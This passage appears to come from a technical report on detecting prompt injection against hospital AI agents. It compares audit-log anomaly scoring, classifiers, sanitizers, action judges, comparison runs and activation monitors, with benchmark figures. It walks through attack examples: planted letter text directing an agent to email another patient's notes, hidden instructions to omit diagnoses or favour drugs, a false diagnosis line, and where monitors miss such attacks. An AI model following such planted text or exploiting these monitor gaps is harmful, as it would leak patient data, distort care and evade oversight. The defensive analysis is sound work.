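When a hospital has no traces, it can still look for unusual sequences in the EHR audit log. A language model normally predicts the next word from the preceding ones, and researchers have trained similar models to predict the next logged action. If the model gave probability p to the action that followed, the surprise is:

s = −log₂ p

An action with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 scores about 10 bits.

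In *Autoregressive Language Models For Estimating the Entropy of Epic EHR Audit Logs*, Warner, Kannampallil and Kim (2023) trained language models on a year of logs from intensive-care clinicians in St. Louis. The logs contained 4,037 types of action, but the average surprise was only about 2.1 bits, equivalent to choosing among 4.3 equally likely actions. Even so, no model predicted the next type of action correctly more than 29% of the time. One session in Epic's mobile app scored as highly surprising, probably because the app logs its own set of actions.

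Legitimate work can also raise the score. Kim, Warner and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring cognitive effort using tabular transformer-based language models*, scored 5.9 million actions by 65 clinicians. Surprise generally rose when clinicians switched between patients or moved to or from their EHR inbox. The largest increase was 1.3 standard deviations for attending physicians and 2.4 for advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Both studies were designed to measure the complexity or mental effort of clinical work, and neither tested the scores on misuse or AI agents.

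An agent with a fixed routine should be more predictable than a doctor, so a surprising action by the agent may mean more. A hospital should keep the highest surprise score in each task as well as the average, because if eleven calls score 0.1 bits each and one scores 10, the average is only 0.9. Repetition can also lower the score. Warner and colleagues found that a second "Notes viewed" was less surprising than the first, so an agent copying one note after another might look more normal as it went on.

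The score also depends on which events the model treats as a sequence. Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson (2026), in *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery*, point out that each log entry belongs to a clinician's session, a patient's care, a team's work and a clinical process. In their example, an emergency physician opens a scan result six minutes after a stroke alert. This may interrupt her work on other patients, but it is an expected step in the stroke patient's care. Conversely, when the authorisation agent opens one more chart, this can look routine in a session of thousands but odd in the history of a patient for whom nobody has ordered anything. Scoring both sequences could reveal this, although Eberhard and colleagues do not test their argument. They also warn that a model may learn one hospital's event names instead of a general pattern of care, so a hospital should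 not assume that a model trained elsewhere will work on its logs.

### When an agent has good reason to take a new path

The main objection to all these methods is that a flexible agent will legitimately do things it has never done before. If an insurer rejects a form, the agent may sensibly look for a specialist's letter that no earlier request needed. TraceAegis would flag this trace just as it would flag an attack.

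How often an agent takes a new path depends on the agent, and a hospital can estimate it from past traces. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the share of past tasks whose path occurred exactly once as the chance that the next task will follow a new path. If 600 of the last 60,000 authorisation requests each followed a path that no other request followed, about 1% of new requests should take an unseen path, or 20 a day if the hospital handles 2,000 requests a day. The estimate assumes that the mix of work stays the same.

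*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) offers a way to study the same problem before launch, by running one task many times and comparing the traces. It hypothesizes that agents vary the order in which they call tools much less than the arguments they pass. If so, checks on order will raise fewer false alarms than checks on arguments. Zavrak's results suggest that arguments are also a good place to hide an attack.

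The best answer to the objection is to narrow the agent's task. An agent that only prepares insurance requests has few reasons to depart from its routine, and if the monitor splits traces into units, the agent can combine familiar steps in new ways without setting off an alarm. Retraining can add legitimate new paths to what the monitor treats as normal, but it can also add attacks that nobody noticed. With TraceAegis, the hospital should rebuild the levels from scratch after an agent update, because new traces alone cannot move a tool back down to a lower level.

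A person should therefore review each new path before it enters the baseline. This can take little work, because one decision may resolve many alarms. If an insurer adds a step to its process and 50 requests follow the same new path that day, the reviewer can approve the path once. The approval should cover only the order of the calls, so that the monitor still checks whether the contents of each request fit together.

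These answers help little with a general assistant that takes any question a clinician asks. Few of its paths will repeat, so most of what the monitor flags will be ordinary work. For that kind of agent, a hospital would do better to rely on written rules and on comparing each access with the clinician's request.

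## Catching prompt injection before the call executes

TraceAegis and Zavrak's detectors evaluate a session only once it is complete. A blocking monitor has to detect the attack partway through the task, from what the agent has read and proposed so far.

### Where a monitor can stop a planted instruction

Suppose again that the referral letter for patient 4711 contains a hidden instruction for the agent to read patient 4712's notes and email them to an address in the letter. The hospital can intervene at four points.

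| Point | What the monitor sees | Added delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the letter | The full text, before the model reads it | One classifier run or model call per document | Unfamiliar wording, and false facts that contain no instruction |
| The model processes the letter | Numbers the model computes internally | Very little, since the model computes them anyway | Attacks unlike those in the detector's training data |
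| The agent proposes to read 4712's notes | The call, its arguments and the task | Microseconds for a rule, about a second for a language model | Calls that fit the task but serve the attacker |
| The agent proposes the email | The recipient and the content | As for the read | Too much data sent to a legitimate recipient |

The patient rule and the new-address rule already stop this attack. Detectors are more useful against instructions that stay within the rules, such as one to attach all of 4711's own notes to the insurer's form.

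If the monitor misses the read but stops the email, the attacker gets nothing, and the hospital can end the task and delete the notes from the agent's working text. The hospital may still have to treat the read as a privacy incident, especially if an outside vendor hosts the agent and so has received the notes. But nobody can recall an email once it is sent. An order written into the chart is nearly as bad, because a nurse may give the drug before a doctor cancels the order.

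A hospital can therefore give reads a quick check and hold outgoing messages and orders for a slower one. It should treat a web lookup as an outgoing message, because the request itself can carry patient data.

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Most of the published numbers come from AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four settings, none of them medical: 16 in banking, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel and 40 in office work. Each security test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, so the 40 office tasks and 14 office goals give 560 pairs. The current version has 949 pairs across all four settings. After each run, the suite checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal and whether it completed the user's task.

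Defences need to be tested on ordinary tasks as well as attacks, because a defence that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Tool Filter, for example, selects the tools a task needs in advance and removes the rest. With the model Qwen3-Max, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6% of ordinary tasks.

That result comes from *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compares its defence with a range of others. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o. The false alarm rate is the share of the 97 harmless tasks in which the defence intervened, and the last two columns are averages over three styles of attack.

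| Defence | Type | False alarms | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 26% | 50% |
| DeBERTa detector | Text classifier | 65% | 10% | 27% |
| Task Shield | Judge of proposed actions | 23% | 5% | 53% |
| MELON | Comparison run | 24% | 1% | 30% |
| AttriGuard | Comparison run | 26% | 4% | 72% |
| AgentSentry | Comparison run | 2% | 0% | 74% |

### Classifying text as it arrives

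A text classifier is a small model trained on examples of planted instructions and ordinary text. It gives each tool result a risk score, and the monitor rejects any result that scores above a threshold. The DeBERTa detector in the table is a widely tested classifier from ProtectAI.

It performs badly on agent tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 65%, it would interrupt about 1,300 of the authorisation agent's 2,000 daily requests, and a tenth of the attacks still succeeded. Two other teams also found that agents completed fewer ordinary tasks when a detector was in use. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that an injection detector cut the share GPT-4o completed from 83% to 41%. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) measured a fall from 62% to 39% with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

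Referral letters could be even harder to screen because doctors routinely write each other instructions, such as to repeat a blood test or stop a drug before a scan. A classifier trained to flag commands could flag many legitimate letters.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the monitor responds. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, scans each tool result for signs of injection and passes suspicious text on with a warning. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the warning is an instruction to distrust the content and return to the user's request. A harmless letter flagged by mistake would still reach the agent, but so would a malicious one, which is why Anthropic adds a second check on the agent's actions.

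### Filtering what goes into and out of tools

A filter tries to remove the harmful part of a document instead of accepting or rejecting the whole. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested two such filters, which they call firewalls. Each is a language model with a fixed prompt. The Sanitizer receives the user's task and a tool result, and rewrites the result without any suspected instructions. The Minimizer acts before the tool runs. It receives the task, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and removes any information from the arguments that the tool does not need.

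In the running example, the Sanitizer would act on the letter and the Minimizer on the email. The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o. It also includes CaMeL, a design that restricts how outside text can affect an agent's actions. The CaMeL figures come from its developers because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
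|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | 58% | 59% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 54% | 55% | 0% |

The Minimizer helped mainly when the attacker wanted private data, and it often removed details the task required. Adding it to the Sanitizer lowered the completion rate without stopping more attacks, because the Sanitizer had already stopped them all. In a hospital, the Minimizer could still be useful on the few calls that send data out, in case the Sanitizer missed an injection in an earlier document.

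Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer had no false positives and missed 0.47% of attacks. They also found that, of nine tasks the agent repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer on, two failed because it had removed necessary content. Removing content from a medical letter could do more harm. The hospital should give the model the filtered copy and keep the original for the chart and the insurer.

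Yu and colleagues filter more strictly. Before each tool call, their system uses a language model to specify the expected data, format and limits. It then extracts only the data that fit from the result. For instance, if the agent needs a date of birth, it receives only a date, so an instruction in the comments field never reaches it.

This suits FHIR fields such as dates and insurance numbers better than letters and clinic notes, where the agent needs long passages. For those, Yu and colleagues added a second module that gives the text to a model and checks whether the model calls a tool in response. If it does, the module prompts the model to delete whatever triggered the call.

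With both modules, the strongest of three attacks succeeded in 0.5% of cases on gpt-oss-120b, down from 26%, and in 0.1% on Qwen3-32B, down from 30%. But the modules also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 62% to 48% on gpt-oss-120b and from 84% to 45% on Qwen3-32B. The second module often misclassified normal data as a trigger, especially with the model that reasoned at greater length.

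Yu and colleagues also describe a gap in most detectors. If the outside text supplies a false fact instead of an instruction, such as a wrong email address for a real doctor, the agent makes the intended call with the wrong value. The address passes the filter because it is correctly formatted, but the new-address rule would still stop the message.

### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A small classifier can learn to recognise patterns in these activations that accompany planted instructions. The classifier adds very little delay because the main model has already done most of the computation. It could also catch an instruction with new wording if the activations show a familiar pattern.

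Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a hospital that uses a commercial model over an API depends on the developer to run an activation classifier. OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect attempts to misuse the model for hacking, not prompt injection. Its published injection rates describe the model's overall behaviour, so they don't show how much an activation classifier would help. A hospital whose vendor offers an activation classifier for prompt injection should ask for its recall and false-positive rate on tool results, as it would for any other monitor.

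Hospitals that run an open-weight model on their own machines could train a classifier themselves. They would need labelled examples from their own documents, and they might have to retrain the classifier whenever they changed the model, because a new model represents text differently.

### Judging the proposed call

A judge is a language model that checks whether a proposed call serves the user's request. Task Shield uses such a judge. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 26% to 5% but also intervened in 23% of harmless tasks.

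According to Anthropic, the judge in the second layer of its auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a letter therefore never reaches the judge, and a hijacked agent can't persuade it to approve a call. But the judge also has no record of where a value came from. If the agent names a job the user never mentioned, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up.

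The judge works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The second runs only if the first flags the call, and it reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the false positive and false negative rates before and after the second stage.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
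| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

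At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, the authorisation agent's 24,000 daily calls would produce about 96 false blocks a day. A blocked call does not have to end the task. Claude Code, for example, tells the agent why the call was refused and lets it try another way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code hands over to a person, or stops if nobody is there.

A hospital would have to change two parts of this design. First, the authorisation agent has no user messages, so a trusted program would need to state the task, based on the work-queue entry. Second, auto mode lets read-only tools such as file searches skip the judge, which makes sense for program code, but opening the wrong patient's chart is itself a privacy violation. At a minimum, the patient rule should check every read.

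Exemptions like this can account for a large share of misses. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 128 variations of software-maintenance jobs. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the judge, and that the judge missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did review. The test varied how specific the request was and how much damage an action could do, which may explain why the miss rate is so much higher than Anthropic's 17%. Neither figure can be assumed to hold in a hospital without a new test.

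Anthropic has since strengthened the judge by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a destination is public or private. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and that the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after this change. A hospital could similarly tell the judge which addresses belong to insurers.

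A person could approve each call instead. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the judge blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5%. All the testers were working on a practice project with nothing of their own at risk, so a careful clerk might do better, but few clerks would stay careful through thousands of approvals a day.

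### Rerunning the step without the suspect text

A comparison run tests what caused a call by changing the agent's input and checking whether the agent still proposes the same call, whereas a judge can only estimate whether the call serves the task.

MELON, the earliest of the three in the table, repeats the agent's run with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes the same call, the retrieved text probably caused it. MELON stopped nearly all attacks on GPT-4o, but the agent completed only 30% of its tasks under attack, partly because MELON stops the agent when both runs make the same call.

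AgentSentry runs a finer comparison after each tool result. It saves the agent's current state and has the model propose its next call under up to four conditions, without executing the calls. In two of the runs, it replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether any retrieved text is meant to control the agent and, if so, which passages are and what they would make the agent do. Ordinary procedures and facts do not count as control. AgentSentry then creates a cleaned copy of the text by deleting the passages the model identified.

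For the referral letter, the four runs might produce these results.

| Run | Request given to the model | Letter | Next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare the authorisation for 4711 | As received | Read 4712's notes |
| 2 | The fixed question | As received | Read 4712's notes |
| 3 | The fixed question | Cleaned | None |
| 4 | Prepare the authorisation for 4711 | Cleaned | Read 4711's insurance details |

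Let pᵢ be the share of repetitions of run i that produce the suspicious call. AgentSentry computes two differences:

L = p₁ − p₄

M = p₂ − p₃

L measures whether the call disappears when the suspect passages are removed and the user's request stays the same. M measures whether those same passages explain what the fixed question revealed. With one repetition of each run, every p is 0 or 1, so here L = 1 − 0 = 1 and M = 1 − 0 = 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm when both are above zero.

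Requiring both conditions avoids a common false alarm. When the insurer's rules ask for a physiotherapy note, the agent's decision to attach one depends on outside text, as it would in an injection. But the rules are an ordinary procedure, so the check that uses the fixed question should not flag them as an attempt to control the agent, and no alarm should be raised.

An injected instruction may not take effect until the agent reaches a call that can send data. So AgentSentry also raises an alarm if the influence of outside text grows over three consecutive tool results, or if the agent proposes a call that the fixed question exposed earlier.

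After an alarm, AgentSentry continues from the cleaned text and allows an outgoing action only if the user's request, the program's trusted state or the cleaned text supports the action's details. In 560 office tests with Qwen3-Max, the agent completed 92% of its tasks under attack when AgentSentry continued this way, compared with 55% when it stopped at each alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

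No attack succeeded in 949 tests on each of three models. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the true success rate on such attacks could still be as high as 0.39%. On GPT-4o, AgentSentry intervened in 2 of 97 harmless tasks, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate between 0.25% and 7.25%. At 2,000 authorisation requests a day, that would mean between 5 and 145 false alarms.

AgentSentry was less accurate on longer tasks, both missing more attacks and interrupting more harmless work. The researchers built 96 attacks that took effect only after many steps, and 11 succeeded. Half of the 96 tried to make the agent send its message to the correct recipient but include data it should not have collected, much like the 26 notes attached to the back-scan request. Seven of these 48 attacks succeeded, compared with 43 when the researchers switched off the check for growing influence. AgentSentry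 also intervened in 9 of 96 harmless long tasks.

With the extra runs, a harmless task with Qwen3-Max took 38 seconds instead of 17 and used 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text by which developers charge. The authorisation agent's twelve calls would probably add more than 21 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a queue of insurance forms, but it may not be for a doctor waiting for an answer. Running the comparison only before outgoing calls would save time, but it would lose the record of growing influence used to catch many of the late attacks.

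### Why AgentDojo may be too easy

Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the Sanitizer's perfect score on AgentDojo a reason to doubt the benchmark. The Sanitizer is an ordinary model with a single prompt, and nobody had tuned it for the test. They argue that many of the planted instructions are easy to spot from their formatting, so a weak defence can score well.

They also found faults in the scoring. In some AgentDojo tests, the planted text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task, whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Other tests demand one exact end state. In one, the agent has to send a summary to a colleague, and the suite counts the task as failed if the colleague's inbox gains two messages, even if one is the correct summary. Fixing such problems raised the completion rate of an undefended GPT-4o under one attack from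 61% to 72%.

A second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, had a larger flaw. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. A third, InjecAgent, does not measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

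Tests with fixed attacks can also make detectors look too effective, because detectors do worse against attackers who adapt to them. On the Slack tasks, the attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from 0% to 30% once the researchers tailored the attacks to it. In the same trial, the rate against PromptArmor, a rival filter with a published rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, reached 76%. The Sanitizer still ranked ahead of PromptArmor.

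Even results on the same benchmark are hard to compare across papers. Zhang and colleagues measured a 33% attack success rate against an undefended GPT-4o on AgentDojo, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 58% with the same undefended model and style of attack. A hospital should therefore compare defences using only results from the same study.

### Injection rates that developers report

An agent can also resist injection without a monitor, because developers train their models to ignore planted instructions. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios run by the security company Gray Swan, Opus 5's attack success rate was 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% across 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% across 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection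 Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. The gap between 3.77% and 20.0% shows how much these rates depend on the attacks and the number of attempts. TechRepublic notes that the rates don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

The kind of agent matters as much. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These results favour connecting a hospital agent through FHIR over having it click through the EHR's screens, although nobody ran the comparison on a hospital system.

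Hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own machines often consider open-weight models, some of which are much easier to compromise. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan found that attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A hospital running Nemotron or Kimi would need its monitor to stop far more attacks than one running Gemini.

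For a strong model, by contrast, it is hard to measure what the monitor adds. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, but without auto mode the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about 2 of 2,160 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, the test provides almost no evidence about how well the judge or the scanner works. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's equivalent feature cut the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its feature.

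### Layers of detectors or limits on what text can do

Anthropic argues for detectors because their errors need not coincide. An attack succeeds only if the scanner misses the planted instruction, the agent follows it, and a judge that has never seen the instruction accepts the resulting call. If the scanner misses 20% of attacks and the judge independently misses 10%, 2% pass both. Tests of whole systems give this argument some support. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and improved safeguards cut the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with auto mode on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

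Detectors also leave the agent free to adapt to an unusual request. A judge can catch an agent that exceeds its task even when no attacker is involved, and Anthropic tuned its own judge mainly for such cases.

Critics reply that a low success rate does not protect against an attacker who can keep trying. Sending a referral letter costs almost nothing, and a single success can expose a whole chart. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. These critics argue that a hospital should build the agent so that outside text cannot determine its actions, even when a detector misses an injection.

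CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. One model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the outside text and extracts values from it, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each call against the hospital's policies before making it. In the running example, the first model would write the twelve-step routine before the second model read the letter, so the planted line could not add a step that reads 4712's notes, however it was worded.

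CaMeL completed 54% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 74% for the Sanitizer, and took 2.5 times as long as the firewalls on two of the four suites. Someone also has to write its policies. Some tasks can't be planned in advance, because the agent learns what to do next only from what it reads. A fixed plan also does not prevent wrong values. For example, the insurer's rules must influence which of 4711's notes the agent attaches, so altered rules could still make it attach too many.

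The critics have the better argument about guarantees, because no published detector result rules out a success rate that a patient attacker could exploit, and the adaptive tests suggest that the true rates are higher than the benchmarks show. The loss of performance matters less for an agent with a narrow job. AgentDojo's tasks vary widely, but the authorisation agent follows nearly the same routine 2,000 times a day, so a hospital could fix its plan, patient and permitted recipients in advance with little loss of performance. Detectors would then only need to check the choices that outside text must still influence, such as which notes to attach. A general assistant would still depend heavily on detectors and on the model's own resistance.

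Neither approach helps if the letter simply gives a false diagnosis. The agent would open the right chart, make the usual calls and send the form to the right insurer, but the diagnosis on the form would be false.

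## Injected text that changes clinical content without unusual access

Suppose a clinic that profits from scans adds a line to the referral letter for patient 4711, saying that a specialist team suspects a spinal infection. The line is written in ordinary medical prose and contains no instructions for the agent. The form then lists a suspected infection as the reason for the scan, yet every check against the written rules passes, the number and order of calls are normal, and the audit log shows only reads that the task required.

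Injected text can also change text that guides treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, a 2026 study of a record-search platform, reproduces prompts that ask for a one-paragraph summary of a patient's active problems for the next doctor, or for a questionnaire filled in from the chart. A false answer to either could affect care without any unusual data access.

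### Restricting the agent does not protect its report

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested how far tighter access control helps. The test application writes hospital reports from synthetic patient records. For Covid-19 cases, it also runs an image classifier on the patient's chest X-ray and retrieves similar X-rays from a reference collection. In the original design, one agent had every tool, and users could alter its prompts from their own browsers. Kearns split the work among four agents, gave each only the tools and data it needed, and had the server build the prompts. A filter also screened each request for text that resembled known injections.

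In the 800 reports Kearns generated without attacks, the redesign raised the share that were accurate from 72.5% to 86.5%. Another 500 trials tested attacks on five small commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The redesign cut the success rate of instructions planted in the reference X-ray records from 31% to 10%, and of those planted in the free-text fields of the patient's own record from 42% to 25%. It also made it impossible to alter the prompt from the browser, an attack that had succeeded 59% of the time.

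Sorting the planted-text attacks by goal shows what remained.

| Attacker's goal | Where the text was | Successes, original design | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 result | Patient's text fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Change the Covid-19 result | Reference X-ray records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Anything outside the report task, such as disclosing data or misusing tools | Either | 26 of 120 (21.7%) | 3 of 120 (2.5%) |

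Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 altered the diagnosis. Altering a diagnosis only requires the report-writing agent to write a different sentence, which is within its job, whereas obtaining another patient's data requires a tool or record that the redesign withheld. Kearns suggests that attacks through the reference X-rays became less effective because text from the X-rays now reached that agent only through another agent's structured output, but the logs were not sufficient to confirm this.

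The most persistent attacks were two planted notes, written as a physician's instruction to report a particular Covid-19 probability, which succeeded against all five models in both designs. The filter rejected only 2 of the 20 text-field attacks, both of which used stock phrases such as an order to ignore previous instructions.

Kearns sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results, scored them alone and without blinding, and ran each one once per model. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a few misjudged cases could not explain the gap between 32 successes in 80 attempts and 3 in 120.

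### Following an injection and harming a patient

Older trials reported much higher success rates. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 108 patient conversations with injected instructions. In 102 of them (94%), the model recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and now outdated. In October 2025 the researchers also tried to make larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. They succeeded in all five attempts with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

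In all these tests, the attacker altered the user's message on its way to the model. An attacker who can only plant text in a referral letter is in a weaker position, so the 94% figure is not an estimate of the risk to the authorisation agent.

In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) test injections in the user's message and in retrieved documents separately, and grade the resulting harm. Grading matters because a model can follow an injection without endangering anyone, for example by citing an invented guideline but still recommending the correct dose. Their benchmark has 9,697 cases, of which 1,226 are attacks (644 in the user's message and 582 in a retrieved document). The rest are harmless or borderline questions, which can show whether a defence refuses too much.

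A language model grades each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical harm). The benchmark's "attack success rate" is the share of answers graded 2 or higher, so it measures harm, while rates elsewhere in this field measure whether the model followed the injected instructions. A second measure counts only answers graded 3 or higher. The table shows both measures for attacks in retrieved documents, with 64 test cases per model and no defence. The first two models come from the main set of 13, and the researchers added the other two in July 2026.

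| Model | Moderate harm or worse | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.6% | 0% |

Llama and Qwen had similar attack success rates, but Llama gave seriously harmful answers almost five times as often. A hospital that compared defences only by attack success could choose one that blocks minor distortions but lets dangerous ones through. Moderate harm still matters, because a misleading sentence may be enough to get a scan refused.

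The absolute rates are weak evidence because they depend heavily on the grader. For direct attacks on Qwen 2.5 72B, the main grader rated about 60% of the answers it could grade as seriously harmful, while two other models rated none that way. The main grader also classed 81% of GPT-5.5's answers to poisoned documents as refusals, so it must have counted at least 14 of the 64 answers as both refusals and moderately harmful.

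Unreadable grades distort the direct-attack figures further, since the benchmark counts them as serious harm. Meditron-7B's reported rate of 98.5% appears to combine 7 answers graded as seriously harmful with 59 whose grades were unreadable, out of 67. GPT-5.5's 62.7% rate for direct attacks uses the same counting rule. Its 0% rate for poisoned documents is more dependable because it can't include any unreadable grades.

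### Detecting an omission from the model's activations

A manipulated summary can look normal while the model's activations still contain signs of the injected instruction that altered it. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) translated those activations into readable text, whereas an ordinary activation classifier gives only a score.

Their main test used the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B and 50 real, de-identified discharge letters. After Gemma wrote its answer, the researchers ran the model again over the letter and the answer. For each token of the answer, they recorded the activations, a list of numbers, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. A second model, the verbaliser, turned each list into a short description. Its developers had trained it together with a third model that reconstructed the numbers from the description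 alone, so the training rewarded descriptions that preserved information.

Finally, a language model judged whether the descriptions showed signs of an injection. Like the judge in Claude Code's auto mode, it did not receive the outside text. For comparison, the same model judged Gemma's answer alone.

In the omission attack, the researchers planted a false style guide with instructions for Gemma to write a short, reassuring paragraph that left out diagnoses, abnormal results and drugs. In the drug attack, they planted instructions for Gemma to favour nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, and aspirin while appearing neutral. They inserted each instruction either as plain text or inside forged copies of the markers that normally identify trusted instructions.

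| Attack | Detected from activations | Detected from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omission, plain text | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Omission, forged markers | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Drug, plain text | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Drug, forged markers | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The attack that the monitor missed most often was also the most effective, with Gemma recommending nifedipine in all 50 answers. With the plain-text version, Gemma recommended it in 35 of 50 answers, and 30 of the 50 revealed the attack by citing an "institutional prescribing note".

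On unaltered letters, the activation monitor raised one false alarm in 50 for each task. The omission result held on Llama 3.3 70B, where the monitor caught 49 and 50 of 50. But for the drug attack with forged markers, it flagged 6 of 50 altered letters and 6 of 50 unaltered ones, so it did not distinguish between them. That 12% false-alarm rate would mean 240 false alarms a day on the authorisation agent's 2,000 requests. The judge's instructions described the general kinds of attack in the test, and the test included no attack designed to evade the monitor.

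The judge detected 2 of 50 cases from the answer, with no access to the letter's contents. This result does not show that output checks fail, because a summary with no diagnoses would stand out beside a chart that lists several.

Like other activation monitors, this one needs access to the model's internals, and it also needs a verbaliser trained for that model. It gives its verdict after the model has finished writing, but this could still be before the model acts. For the authorisation agent, the check would run between drafting the form (call 10) and sending it (call 12). The verbaliser has to write a description for every token, which Hauke and colleagues acknowledge takes considerably more computation than a simple classifier. They report no running times.

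Descriptions of the activations might give an earlier warning. In a separate test, they showed concern while Gemma was still reading most of 20 openly harmful requests, and for none of 20 harmless ones. But they also showed concern for the six harmful requests that Gemma went on to fulfil, and the researchers did not run this test on planted instructions.

### Checking the draft against the record

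Checking a draft against the source record works with any model, because it needs only the draft and the chart. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) proposed verifying generated clinical text against the EHR this way. The monitor splits the draft into separate statements and looks for evidence on each. The invented example below shows what the result might look like for patient 4711.

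| Statement in the draft | Evidence in the hospital's own record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completed six weeks of physiotherapy | Physiotherapy notes covering seven weeks | Supported |
| Suspected spinal infection | Normal temperature and blood tests; no mention of infection | Not supported |
| No history of cancer | Breast cancer in the list of diagnoses | Contradicted |

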